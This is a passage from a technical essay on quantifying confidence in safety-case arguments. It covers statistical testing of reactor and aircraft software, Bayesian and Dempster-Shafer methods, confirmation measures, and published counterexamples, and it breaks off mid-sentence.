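Earlier parts of the argument used "confidence" to mean an assessor's subjective probability that a claim is true. The 99% in this classical calculation is slightly different, because it is based on the chance that a bad system would pass the tests. To turn that into the chance that a system which has passed is bad, the assessor needs a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of the pfd before any testing.

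If the assessor initially treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^(N+1) that the pfd is below p, almost the same as the classical figure. But that prior is strange for a reactor protection system, because it gives a 50% chance that the system fails on more than half of its demands. An assessor who has studied the design would start with a much better opinion of it.

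### What the calculation assumes

The test demands have to resemble real ones. Testers draw them from an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of demand occurs in use. Suppose a program always fails when a pipe breaks while a certain pump is off. This situation accounts for one real demand in 500, but the testers think it accounts for one in 10,000. The program then has a 63% chance of passing all 4,603 tests, even though its real pfd is 0.002, twice the claimed limit.

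Real profiles involve much judgement. Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, describes statistical testing at EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations. One set of tests covered relays that protect the motors of gas circulators, which drive cooling gas through a reactor. The testers simulated several operating sequences, such as starting up, and gave equal weight to four protective functions in each. They concluded with high confidence that the pfd was better than 1/100. Equal weights are easy to defend if nobody knows which function the plant will need most. If plant records showed that one kind of electrical fault was ten times as common as another, the confidence figure would no longer strictly apply.

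Tests must also be independent, so the result of one can't affect the next. ONR expects testers to put the system into an identical state before each test, but this can hide faults that build up over weeks of running, such as memory that slowly fills up. A long trial on site may catch them, and ONR separately suggests running a top-class reactor safety system for, say, 12 months before active commissioning.

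The software that goes into service must be the version the engineers tested, with the same configuration. If they change it after a failure, they have to start counting test runs again. EDF tested a device that should raise an alarm when a strain gauge reading changes by more than 60 units in seven seconds. It missed some changes just beyond that limit because an undocumented feature rounded the time interval to the nearest five seconds. The engineers changed the settings and ran a fresh set of tests, which the device passed.

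Finally, the test oracle, the person or mechanism that decides whether each outcome was correct, has to detect every failure. EDF, for example, compared a new valve controller's behaviour with that of a model controller and the obsolete controller it would replace.

Suppose the oracle notices only half of all failures. A system with a pfd of 0.001 then appears to fail only once in 2,000 demands, and its chance of getting through 4,603 tests without a *noticed* failure is

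0.9995^4,603 ≈ 0.10

The tests therefore give about 90% confidence instead of 99%. If the oracle misses failures at random, the testers can recover the 99% by doubling the number of tests. If it always misses one kind of failure, perhaps because it contains the same mistake as the software, more tests won't reveal those failures.

People also have to decide what counts as a failure. In another EDF test, an alarm panel responded more slowly than expected and took longer to restart after losing power. The engineers consulted the manufacturer, accepted this behaviour and added it to the operating instructions. That may have been reasonable, but when engineers make such decisions after seeing the results, a claim of "no failures" depends partly on those decisions, and a reviewer should ask for the reasons.

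Much of the work goes into the operational profile and the test harness rather than the test runs. At one minute each, 46,050 tests take 32 days. For the relays, EDF spent three to six months specifying the tests and about six months running and analysing them, at a cost of £50,000 to £70,000.

The tests also find faults, so they have some value even for people who distrust the final reliability figure. A case study in REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research, reports a trial on turret-control software that engineers had already tested by standard industrial methods. Statistical testing found all the faults that those methods had found, as well as some new ones. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one program.

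### Making the step deductive

In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby build a small assurance case from this kind of testing and improve it by addressing one doubt at a time. In the first version, the analyst claims directly from a test report that the pfd is below some value x, with some confidence c. That single step combines an observation with a statistical theory, so a reviewer who doubts the theory can't challenge it separately.

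The analyst splits the link between the test report and the claim about the probability of failure on demand (pfd) into two steps. First, the report supports only the claim that "the system passed N tests", which is a measured fact. Then a substitution step, one of Assurance 2.0's five building blocks, leads from this fact to the pfd claim. The side-claim for this step is that the statistical model is valid and correctly applied. This includes the assumptions about profiles and independence, for which the analyst needs evidence.

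Next, the analyst asks whether an unreliable system could also have "passed N tests". It could, if failures between the passes were ignored. A system that fails every second demand passes 4,603 tests after about 9,200 attempts. The analyst therefore changes the claim to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". "Successive" rules out counting scattered passes, and "no other failures" rules out picking a lucky stretch from a longer record.

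The confidence figure should also be interpreted more narrowly, as covering only the chance that random demands happened to miss the system's faults. It doesn't cover a bad oracle, a badly run test or the wrong version of the software. Bloomfield and Rushby put those doubts in a separate branch about the soundness of the testing. An analyst could instead combine all the doubts numerically in a Bayesian network, but they think people can seldom supply credible values for all the probabilities it needs.

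With numbers, and with the other branch's conditions included in the side-claim, the step looks like this:

- Claim: the tests give 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001.
  - Subclaim: the system handled 4,603 successive demands without failure, and there were no other failures.
  - Side-claim: the testers drew the demands independently from a correct operational profile, they tested the software that will go into service, and the oracle would have noticed any failure.

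This step is deductive because the claim follows by arithmetic if the subclaim and the side-claim are true. The step would be inductive if the claim were "the pfd is below 0.001", because a system with a pfd of exactly 0.001 still has a 1% chance of passing. Putting the probability inside the claim weakens the claim, so the evidence can guarantee it.

Once the claim includes a confidence level, the author can trade confidence against the pfd bound. The same 4,603 tests give 99.9% confidence in a pfd below 0.0015, 90% in one below 0.0005, and 37% in one below 0.0001. All three claims are true, so the author has to decide which one the safety case needs.

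Claims of this form can also support further deductive steps. EDF's strain detector sends its signal to the alarm panel, and the engineers needed a pfd of 1/100 for the two devices together. They had no facility for running thousands of tests on the whole chain, so they tested each device separately, at least about 3,000 times. By the formula, 3,000 failure-free tests give 99% confidence that a device's pfd is below about 0.0015. If the chain fails only when at least one device fails, its pfd is below the sum, about 0.003, well within the target. The 1% doubts about the two devices also add up, so confidence in the combined figure is at least 98%. The side-claim is that nothing else, such as a bad connection between the devices, can break the chain.

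At some point, though, somebody has to act on a claim that contains a confidence figure. Suppose an assessor accepts the 99% as a personal degree of belief and knows nothing at all about the other 1%. In the worst case, the system always fails if the pfd isn't below 0.001. The assessor's probability that it will fail on the next demand could then be as high as

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

This is eleven times the pfd in the claim. The worst case is far too pessimistic here, since a system that always fails would never have passed the tests. But the claim "99% confidence in a pfd below 0.001" alone no longer rules out such a system. An assessor who wants to use 0.001 as the pfd must either find a better argument about the remaining 1% or decide that 99% is good enough. That decision is much like setting the threshold for leaf claims in Rushby's 2015 proposal, except that the assessor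 makes it higher up in the argument.

### Where testing runs out

For aircraft, regulators associate catastrophic failures with a rate of no more than one in a billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of getting through t hours without one is e^(−λt). For 99% confidence that the rate is below λ, testers therefore need

t = ln(100) / λ = 4.6 / 10⁻⁹ = 4.6 billion hours

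That is about 525,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would need more than 500 years, with no failures and no changes to the software.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, used this kind of argument to conclude that nobody can establish such low failure rates by testing software before it goes into service. The number of test hours follows directly from the formula, so designing cleverer tests wouldn't solve the problem. Most of the confidence in a safety case for such a system has to come from other sources.

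### Adding confidence from the design argument

The obvious place to look is the argument about the design. Software with no relevant faults never suffers a critical failure, however long it runs. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore split the probability of failure in two:

probability of failure = probability that the software is faulty × probability that it fails if faulty

Bloomfield and Rushby think early nuclear practice in effect assumed that the software was faulty and used extensive testing to show that it failed less than once in 1,000 demands. If regulators had been 90% confident that the software was free of critical faults, testers would only have needed to show that *faulty* software would fail less than once in 100 demands, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. For 99% confidence in the test results, they would have needed 459 tests instead of 4,603. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this simple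 version cuts "a lot of corners", such as ignoring the difference between chance and incomplete knowledge.

Bloomfield and Rushby read aircraft certification as assuming the opposite, that faulty software will certainly fail. To reach one failure in a billion hours, assessors would then need to be 99.9999999% confident that the software has no critical faults, which Bloomfield and Rushby call completely implausible. They turn instead to the requirement behind that number, the American rule that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. So the useful quantity is the chance of surviving a large but finite number of demands.

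Write P for the assessors' confidence that the software has no critical faults, and q for its pfd if it does have some. The chance of surviving n demands is

P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^n

The first term doesn't shrink as n grows, so if P is 0.9, the software has at least a 90% chance of surviving any number of demands. That still isn't very reassuring, because regulators who certify ten types of aircraft on this basis should expect one to have a critical fault.

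A failure-free record improves the odds. Suppose the software has already survived r demands, and we want the chance that it will survive another r. By Bayes' rule, this is the chance of surviving all 2r demands divided by the chance of surviving the first r:

(0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^(2r)) / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^r)

Nobody knows q, so *conservative Bayesian inference* uses the value that makes the result as bad as possible. Write x for (1 − q)^r, the chance that faulty software survives the first r demands. Multiplying top and bottom by ten gives

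(9 + x²) / (9 + x)

Across all values of q, the chance of surviving another r demands is smallest when x² + 18x − 9 = 0, which gives x = √90 − 9 ≈ 0.487 and a chance of about 0.974. With 90% prior confidence, a failure-free record therefore gives at least about a 97.4% chance that an equally long run of future demands will also be failure-free.

If 900 of 1,000 such systems are fault-free and the other 100 have the worst value of q, about 49 of the faulty ones survive the first r demands, and about 24 of those survive the next r. So roughly 949 systems get through the first period, and about 924 of them, or 97.4%, also get through the second.

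The worst q is a moderate one, about 0.0007 (one failure in 1,400 demands) if r is 1,000. If q were much higher, the software would probably have failed already, and if it were much lower, the software would probably survive the next 1,000 demands too.

The worst case places the whole 10% on one failure rate rather than spreading it over several. If we replace a mixture of values of x by their average, the denominator stays the same and the numerator stays the same or falls, because the average of x² is never less than the square of the average of x. Bloomfield and Rushby credit Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo with the general proof.

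The guarantee depends mainly on how confident the design argument makes the assessor that the software is fault-free. With 99% prior confidence, the guaranteed chance of another r failure-free demands rises to 99.7%, and with 50% it falls to 83%. With no prior confidence, nothing is guaranteed in the worst case, because a very unreliable system may have been lucky so far. Even an assessor who treats every probability of failure on demand (pfd) as equally likely gets only about a 50% chance.

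The guarantee also weakens as we look further ahead. With 90% prior confidence, the chance of surviving nine times as many demands as in the record is at least 92.9%, only slightly above the 90% we had without any record. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, whereas the Airbus A320 series had made more than 150 million by 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that, at first, regulators need confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then extend the record used for the next six. If the record doubles each time, it grows from 1,000 flights to 150 million in about 17 steps.

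This plausibly explains how certification can work even though nobody can test for a billion hours. It also means that passengers take part in the test. Bloomfield and Rushby rely on airlines to report incidents promptly and on regulators to order repairs, and they say the method can't work without a genuine safety culture. They cite the two Boeing 737 Max crashes as an example of what happens when that culture fails.

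### Where the division breaks down

One possible source for the 90% the method needs is formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that software meets its specification. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has explored this through HARDENS, a demonstration of a system for shutting down a reactor. Its developers tried to make the software correct by construction, using formal methods to connect each stage of development to the next. According to the abstract of a talk by Robin Bloomfield on the website of SoS-VO, an online security research community, the NRC wants to learn in the longer term whether such methods can provide enough assurance without a second, different protection system.

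*Assuring Transformative Technologies* (Bloomfield, 2024) describes how Bloomfield's team used HARDENS as a case study for Assurance 2.0. The argument covers whether the developers captured the requirements correctly and whether the system implements them. Ten general theories are enough to explain its core. The team also recorded doubts, for example about handwritten code and places where developers translated one description into another without a formal proof. Some evidence didn't exist as finished documents, so the team assumed anyone could regenerate it by following the project's instructions.

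The case study doesn't provide the 90%. Bloomfield's team left out the confidence calculation and the theory linking the probability of zero defects to risk, and they did not try to judge whether HARDENS would be acceptable in a real reactor. They showed how to lay out an argument for such a system, but a regulator would still need to decide how much to believe it.

Using that degree of belief as a number goes beyond Rushby's 2015 rule, which treats leaf claims as settled once they pass the threshold. Conservative Bayesian inference requires a probability that the software has no critical faults, which is the top claim of the design argument. This probability has to reflect the remaining doubts about all the leaf claims and interior steps. The test record then enters the argument above that top claim, not at the bottom.

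Bloomfield and Rushby present the calculation as a separate theory outside the safety case, but note that an author could add it to the case as another substitution step. That step could be deductive, because the 97.4% follows mathematically if the prior confidence is at least 90%, the software has survived r demands, and the earlier assumptions hold that the demands were realistic and any failures were noticed. The premise about confidence is unusual because it is a claim about how convincing the rest of the argument is, which nobody can check by testing the software.

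It also risks counting evidence twice. If the 90% already reflects the r successful tests, using them again to reach 97.4% would exaggerate the confidence. The author therefore has to show that the prior confidence came from other evidence, such as proofs and code reviews.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that the method needs prior confidence above 0.9 to produce useful results, and that generic ways of calculating confidence from the individual claims may not easily produce a figure that high. They expect assessors to reach it by judging the case as a whole, so the precise statistical result in this example depends on a number that comes from neither deduction nor statistical testing.

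## A fallible test oracle: judging whether test evidence is strong enough

Under Rushby's 2015 rule, assessors accept a leaf claim once the evidence for it is strong enough. The calculation for reactor software derived a confidence figure from failure-free tests, but that figure depends on the assumption that the test oracle detects every failure. Since an oracle can be wrong, assessors need a way to judge how strongly a passed test supports a claim when a faulty system might also have passed.

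### Why a high probability is not enough

If C is a claim, such as "the program is correct", and E is evidence, such as "the program passed its tests", then P(C|E) is the probability that the claim is true given the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the claim may have been probable before the evidence was considered, so a high P(C|E), though a seemingly natural criterion for accepting the claim, doesn't show that the evidence supports it. For example, an assessor who knows the developers well might be 98% sure that their program is correct. If the developers then report that it compiles, the assessor is still 98% sure, because nearly all programs compile by the time anyone reviews them.

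Tests can be almost as uninformative. If every correct program would pass a set of tests, but so would nine out of ten faulty ones, a pass raises the assessor's confidence that the program is correct from 98% to only 98.2%. The assessor should therefore compare P(E|C), the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, with P(E|not C), its probability if the claim is false. Rushby adds that P(E|C) seems easier to estimate than P(C|E), because people find it easier to predict an observation from a claim than to infer the claim from the observation.

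A confirmation measure turns such probabilities into a single number. I. J. Good's measure comes from his codebreaking work with Alan Turing during the Second World War:

Good's measure = log [ P(E|C) / P(E|not C) ]

John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed another in 1952:

Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure = [ P(E|C) − P(E|not C) ] / [ P(E|C) + P(E|not C) ]

Both measures are zero when the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and positive when the evidence favours the claim. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure never exceeds 1. The two always rank evidence in the same order, because both depend only on the ratio r = P(E|C)/P(E|not C). By Bayes' rule, r is also the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds on the claim. For the tests that nine out of ten faulty programs pass, r is about 1.11 and Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure is only about 0.05.

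A high value isn't enough either. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a medical test that detects a disease in everyone who has it but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. The ratio r is 10, and Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure is 0.82. But if only 1% of the population has the disease, out of 1,000 people, ten sick and 99 healthy ones test positive, so someone with a positive result has only a 9% chance of being ill.

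Most people guess a much higher figure. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that these people are instinctively judging how strongly the evidence confirms the claim, which would make confirmation measures more natural to use than they seem. Even if so, an assessor who relied on this instinct alone would accept a claim that is probably false.

Rushby recommends considering several quantities before deciding whether the evidence is strong enough. In Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), assessors first use a confirmation measure to check that the evidence discriminates, then use P(C|E) as their confidence in the claim.

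### Specification, system, oracle and test result

Rushby applies these measures to an invented software project in which engineers derive both the system and the test oracle from the same specification. A mistake in the specification can therefore produce a faulty system and an oracle that fails to detect the fault. Rushby adapted the example from a larger model in Littlewood and Wright's *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007).

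The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing directly affects another. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes with arrows into it. Here, arrows run from the specification to the system and the oracle, and from those two to the test result. Rushby chose these probabilities:

- The specification is correct with probability 99%.
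- The system is correct with probability 99% if the specification is correct, and 50% if it isn't.
- The oracle is correct with probability 95% if the specification is correct, and 2% if it isn't.
- A correct system passes the tests with probability 100% if the oracle is correct, and 50% if it isn't.
- A faulty system passes with probability 5% if the oracle is correct, and 30% if it isn't.

Write Z for the specification, S for the system, O for the oracle and T for the test result. The probability of any combination is the product of the table entries:

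P(Z, S, O, T) = P(Z) × P(S|Z) × P(O|Z) × P(T|S, O)

There is no arrow between the system and the oracle, so once we know whether the specification is correct, we learn nothing more about the oracle from the system. Until we know that, finding a fault in the system raises the probability that the oracle is bad, because both may have inherited the same mistake from the specification. Software such as Hugin, the tool Rushby used, lets the user fix the value of one node and recalculates the probabilities of the others.

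Rushby reports that a correct system passes the tests with probability 98.53% and a faulty one with probability 33.07%. He gives Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure as 0.49. From the first two entries in the list, the probability that the system is correct is already 98.51% before any testing. A pass raises it only to 99.49%, and he finds that after a failed test it is still 59.21%.

Rushby traces much of the weakness to the oracle, which strongly affects the result but which nobody has checked. He can't see an easy way to assess an oracle directly, so he adds a check on whether the specification is testable. A correct specification gets a high rating with probability 95%, an incorrect one with probability 20%. The oracle now depends on the rating as well:

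| Specification | Oracle correct after a high rating | Oracle correct after a low rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99% | 70% |
| Incorrect | 2% | 1% |

If the engineers test only when the rating is high, Rushby's probability that a correct system passes rises to 99.45%, and the probability that a faulty one passes falls to 13.33%. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure rises to 0.76. Rushby suggests that similar reasoning may explain the DO-178C objective that requirements be verifiable.

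### A mistake in the example

The figure of 33.07% can't be right. A faulty system passes with probability 5% if the oracle is correct and 30% if it isn't, so its overall chance of passing must be between 5% and 30%, however often the oracle is wrong.

We can find the correct figure by imagining 10,000 projects. The specification is correct in 9,900 of them, and 1% of those, or 99, have faulty systems. Half of the other 100 also have faulty systems, which makes 149 altogether.

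Averaged over high and low ratings, the probability of a correct oracle in the table is 97.55% if the specification is correct and 1.2% if it isn't. Of the 149 faulty systems, about 97 therefore have a correct oracle and 52 a bad one. About 5 of the 97 and 16 of the 52 pass. Without rounding these counts, the total is roughly 20 out of 149, or 13.70%.

The same calculation with only the highly rated specifications gives 7.58%:

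| | Rushby's figure | Figure from the printed entries |
|---|---|---|
| *Without the testability requirement* | | |
| Correct system passes | 98.53% | 98.53% |
| Faulty system passes | 33.07% | 13.70% |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| *With the testability requirement* | | |
| Correct system passes | 99.45% | 99.45% |
| Faulty system passes | 13.33% | 7.58% |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure | 0.76 | 0.86 |

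Replacing the printed entry of 30% with 6/7 (about 86%) reproduces all of Rushby's figures, apart from a rounding slip (his 0.49 should be 0.50). Weights of 30 for a pass and 5 for a failure, scaled to total 100%, would give exactly 6/7. Somebody may have typed a wrong weight into the software, but that is a guess.

With the oracle probabilities in the first list, 95% and 2%, a correct system would pass with probability 97.26%, not the 98.53% Rushby gives. This smaller discrepancy disappears only if the network already includes the testability rating, with its value unknown.

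The testability check still helps after the correction, because it makes a correct oracle more likely and a correct oracle lets fewer faulty systems through. This holds for any entry above 5%, but the size of the benefit changes. The check cuts a faulty system's chance of passing by 60% in Rushby's figures and by 45% with the printed entries. This difference matters when deciding whether to use the check, because it also sends back 575 of the 10,000 specifications, 495 of which are correct.

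Bloomfield and Rushby repeat the example in their 2025 report, with the same printed entries and the same impossible 33.07%.

### Invented numbers and an unspecified threshold

Rushby says his probabilities were "plucked from the air" and can't be considered realistic. Experts might be able to supply better ones, but he thinks the main use of such models is to let people change the numbers and learn which parts of the evidence matter most. In the slides for his 2015 talk, he says these methods can help to decide what evidence a standard such as DO-178C should require, but he does not advocate using them to evaluate individual arguments.

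The mistake in the example partly supports this defence, because the model correctly identified the oracle as a weak point even though one table entry was badly wrong. But anyone who makes this defence also concedes that an assessor can't learn from the model whether to accept a particular claim. Rushby objects to inductive interior steps partly because nobody can measure the gap in them. Assessors don't usually have a measurement at the ends of the argument either. They use their judgement after asking better questions, such as how often a faulty system would pass.

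Rushby also doesn't say how high the threshold should be, writing only of "some threshold of credibility". Nešić et al. (2021) describe other methods that similarly treat a claim as true if the calculated belief in it exceeds a predefined threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby say the threshold should balance confidence against cost, and note that people often set it informally, if they state it at all.

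Setting a numerical threshold requires choosing a measure first, and different measures can rank the same evidence differently. Ellery Eells's measure is the increase in probability, P(C|E) − P(C). Suppose one piece of evidence raises an assessor's confidence in a claim from 98% to 99.9%, and another raises confidence in a different claim from 50% to 80%. The first multiplies the odds by about 20 and the second by 4, so the first scores higher on Good's measure, but the second scores higher on Eells's, by 0.30 to 0.019.

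Bloomfield and Rushby expect the measures to agree in most safety cases, because engineers want strong evidence. But assessors of critical systems often start out confident. If they are already 98% sure, Eells's measure can't exceed 0.02 however good the evidence is, so a fixed threshold on it would be useless to them.

Good's measure also gives odd results, because evidence can score higher for two claims together than for either one alone. Suppose evidence raises confidence in each of two independent claims from 50% to 80%, which multiplies the odds on each by 4. If the claims remain independent, the probability that both are true rises from 25% to 64%, which multiplies the odds by 5.3. Assessors who require a factor of 5 would reject each claim separately but accept the two when an author combines them into one.

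Shogenji's measure avoids this problem:

Shogenji's measure = 1 − log P(C|E) / log P(C)

This measure gives 0.68 for each claim and 0.68 for the pair. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss it but are generally content with the simpler measures, again because strong evidence should score well on all of them. That reasoning doesn't help with evidence close to the threshold, where assessors most need a rule.

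### Combining tests with a proof

A project with weak test evidence can look for evidence of another kind. Write E1 for the evidence so far and E2 for a new item. Bloomfield and Rushby derive this equation for how much E2 adds:

P(C|E1 and E2) / P(C|E1) = P(E2|C and E1) / P(E2|E1)

The right-hand side is large when E2 is unlikely given only the earlier evidence, but likely if the claim is also true. After a program has passed thousands of tests, another pass is already expected and adds very little. A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification could add much more.

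British Defence Standard 00-55 suggested combining two "legs" of argument, logical proof and statistical testing. Littlewood and Wright modelled both legs in a single Bayesian network to assess the claim that the system's probability of failure on demand is below 1/1,000. They assumed, pessimistically, that a bad oracle never reports a failure and that a proof against an incorrect specification always succeeds.

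In one example, 4,602 failure-free tests alone leave a 12% doubt about the claim, and a successful proof alone also leaves 12%. Together they leave 4.5%. This is more than the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would give, because the tests and the proof aren't independent. The same mistake in the specification can affect both.

The strength of this dependence can greatly affect the combined doubt. Littlewood and Wright consider an assessor who is 80% sure that the specification is correct and assumes that a proof against a correct specification is infallible. The combined doubt is 0.02% if the oracle would be correct whenever the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as large, if the oracle would always share the specification's mistake.

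Passing tests can even reduce confidence. In another example, an assessor's confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure. A long run of passes could mean that the system is reliable or that the oracle misses failures. Here the probability of a bad oracle rises from less than 1% to 47%, which casts doubt on the specification and, in turn, on the system.

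Adding a successful proof to successful tests can also lower confidence. In another example, confidence starts at 80%. A successful proof alone raises it to 96.6%, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone raise it to 99.96%, but both together raise it to only 96.7%. This assessor thinks a system built from a correct specification has only about a 1% chance of being perfect, so a proof is unlikely to succeed if the specification is correct. In this model, a proof against an incorrect specification always succeeds, so a successful proof makes an incorrect specification more likely.

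Littlewood and Wright found these cases by searching for parameter values that would produce them. They admit that some of the values look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would have such effects, but they conclude that people shouldn't naively trust the numbers from a Bayesian network. They could explain the strange results only because they had worked out the formulas. Someone who entered one set of numbers into a software tool might never have noticed them.

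Rushby took only the testing leg from their network. He would rather evaluate testing and proof separately, then write a logical argument for using them together that addresses the strengths and weaknesses of each. He objects to methods that calculate confidence for a whole safety case from its evidence, because he thinks they ignore the reasoning in between and treat the case as a collection of evidence whose subclaims don't affect the result.

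The results of evaluating the two legs separately don't determine the combined result. Littlewood and Wright found no standard way to build a network for both legs from a network for each, because somebody has to add the dependence between them. If assessors accept each leg once it passes a threshold, the logical argument has to include what the legs share. The obvious way is to add "the specification is correct" as a subclaim with its own evidence. This works well if the evidence is strong enough to establish whether the specification is correct, but it doesn't help an assessor who is 80% sure, because the subclaim would probably fall short of any reasonable threshold.

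By 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby are more open to using Bayesian networks. They still prefer a separately justified theory for a particular combination of evidence. Such a theory might explain that one kind of test finds certain classes of fault and a certain code analysis finds others. But they now recommend a Bayesian network to supplement or replace simpler confidence calculations when the subclaims of a step depend on one another in complicated ways. They add that drawing the network should be enough to reveal these dependencies. For testing and proof, it would show arrows from the specification to the system, the oracle and the outcome of the proof.

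## Twelve methods for carrying confidence up an argument, and the counterexamples to them

Suppose a safety case rests on 20 leaf claims, and the assessors accept each one because they are 95% sure of it. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all 20 claims are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Assessors who don't know how the doubts are related can't guarantee even 36%. In the worst case, no two claims are ever false together, so the 20 doubts of 5% add up to 100% and one claim is always false.

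Philosophers know a version of this problem as the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable. They conflict only if believing each statement commits the author to believing that they are all true.

Rushby's 2015 rule puts assessors in the author's position. They accept each leaf claim as settled once it passes the threshold, then deduce the top claim without noticing the 36%. A higher threshold helps, but it has to rise with the size of the case. To keep the sum of the doubts below 5%, 20 leaf claims need more than 99.75% confidence each, and 200 need more than 99.975%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) raises the same concern about real arguments, which are typically large enough for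 small doubts about the leaf claims to add up to a significant total.

### What a valid argument guarantees

The philosopher Ernest Adams proved that in a valid argument the doubt about the conclusion is never greater than the sum of the doubts about the premises:

doubt(conclusion) ≤ doubt(premise 1) + ... + doubt(premise n)

If all the premises are true, the conclusion is true, so the conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false.

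Suppose the print shop's doubt is 2% about its guillotine's blade, 1% about electric shocks and 5% about the list of hazards. The doubt about the top claim is then at most 8%, however the three doubts are related. If the shop deletes the side-claim about the list, the other two doubts add up to only 3%, but this sum no longer limits the doubt about the top claim, because both subclaims could be true of a machine that throws off splinters every day.

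A deductive step therefore lets an engineer calculate an upper limit on the doubt about the conclusion from numbers for the premises alone. Somebody still has to supply the 5% for the list of hazards. An engineer who could put the same 5% limit on the gap in an inductive step could add it to the 3% and get the same upper limit, but Rushby doubts that anyone can measure a gap without saying what it consists of.

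In a large case the ceiling soon reaches 100%, which is correct but useless. It also covers only the worst case, because a conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. For example, a guillotine with an overlooked hazard may never hurt anybody. Researchers have therefore looked for calculations that give a more informative figure for the top claim.

### Twelve methods and Dempster-Shafer theory

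In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such methods from fifteen papers. A shorter journal version appeared in 2017. Five of the methods use Bayesian networks. One, by Shuichiro Yamamoto, takes weighted averages of scores between −2 and 2. The other six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory.

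Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some weight uncommitted, whereas a probability has to divide all of it between "true" and "false". An inspector who has looked at a machine guard might put 0.8 on "it works", 0.1 on "it doesn't" and leave 0.1 open. The *belief* that the guard works is then 0.8, and the *plausibility*, which is one minus the belief that it doesn't work, is 0.9. Audun Jøsang's "opinion triangle" expresses the same idea as amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) calculates with such opinions across a whole argument, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses them to update confidence at runtime.

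Dempster's rule combines the opinions of independent sources. Suppose a second inspector holds the same opinion of the same guard. We multiply each of the first inspector's amounts by each of the second's and sort the products:

- Works: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.80
- Doesn't work: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03
- Open: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- Contradictory: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16

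The rule discards the contradictory part and rescales the rest to add up to 1, so the belief that the guard works rises to 0.80/0.84, or 95%. A third inspector who agrees brings it to 99%. If a fourth holds the opposite opinion, with 0.8 on "it doesn't work", the belief falls back to 95%.

This is reasonable if all four have examined the same guard. But suppose each has examined a different guard, and the machine is safe only if all four guards work. If the belief that the fourth guard works is 10% and its plausibility is 20%, the plausibility that all four work can't exceed 20%. Applying Dempster's rule anyway would let the evidence that three guards work outweigh the evidence that the fourth doesn't.

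Zeng, Lu and Zhong use a modified version of the rule to combine confidence in different safety requirements. In Graydon and Holloway's optimistic version of their example, the assessor is very confident that a program meets each of its four requirements, and the calculation puts 98.8% of the belief about the top claim in the category "very high confidence". When Graydon and Holloway changed the confidence in the fourth requirement to very *low*, the figure fell only to 97.3%.

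### Altering the authors' own examples

The proponents of most of these methods had tested each one on a single worked example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced each example, then changed a few inputs and looked for an implausible answer. They kept the original weights and combination rules where possible, which made it harder to accuse them of misusing the method. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for altering.

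In six of the methods, good evidence in one place could hide bad evidence in another. Yamamoto's method, for example, averages scores. In a system with ten hazards, nine score 2 ("strongly satisfied") and the tenth scores −1, because the only evidence about it is the responsible engineer's opinion that it probably isn't under control. The average over the hazards is (9 × 2 − 1)/10 = 1.7. Averaging this with another branch that scores 2 gives the top claim 1.85, which still rounds to "strongly satisfied".

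Three methods also gave different answers depending on how the analyst divided the hazards. If the analyst combines the nine well-controlled hazards into one broad hazard, the average over hazards becomes (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and the top claim drops to 1.25, even though the machine and the evidence are the same.

The effect is larger in a Dempster-Shafer method by Ayoub and colleagues. In an example with 21 hazards, Graydon and Holloway weakened the evidence for one hazard so that its "sufficiency" fell from 80% to 5%. The sufficiency of the top claim fell only from 80.1% to 76.5%. When they merged 19 of the other hazards into one, the top claim's sufficiency fell to 7.9%.

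One Bayesian-network method, by Zhao and colleagues, barely responds to doubts about the list of hazards. The original example gives 89.460% confidence that a system is safe, on the assumption that the assessor is 85% sure that the list is complete. Graydon and Holloway raised the 85% to 99.9% and got 89.996%. They then lowered it to 0.1% and still got 86.404%. An assessor who is almost certain that the list leaves something out would thus be 86% sure that the system is safe. (Bloomfield and Rushby later quote the low input as 0.01%, but 86.404% belongs to 0.1%.)

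If c is the confidence that the list is complete, all three results fit the formula

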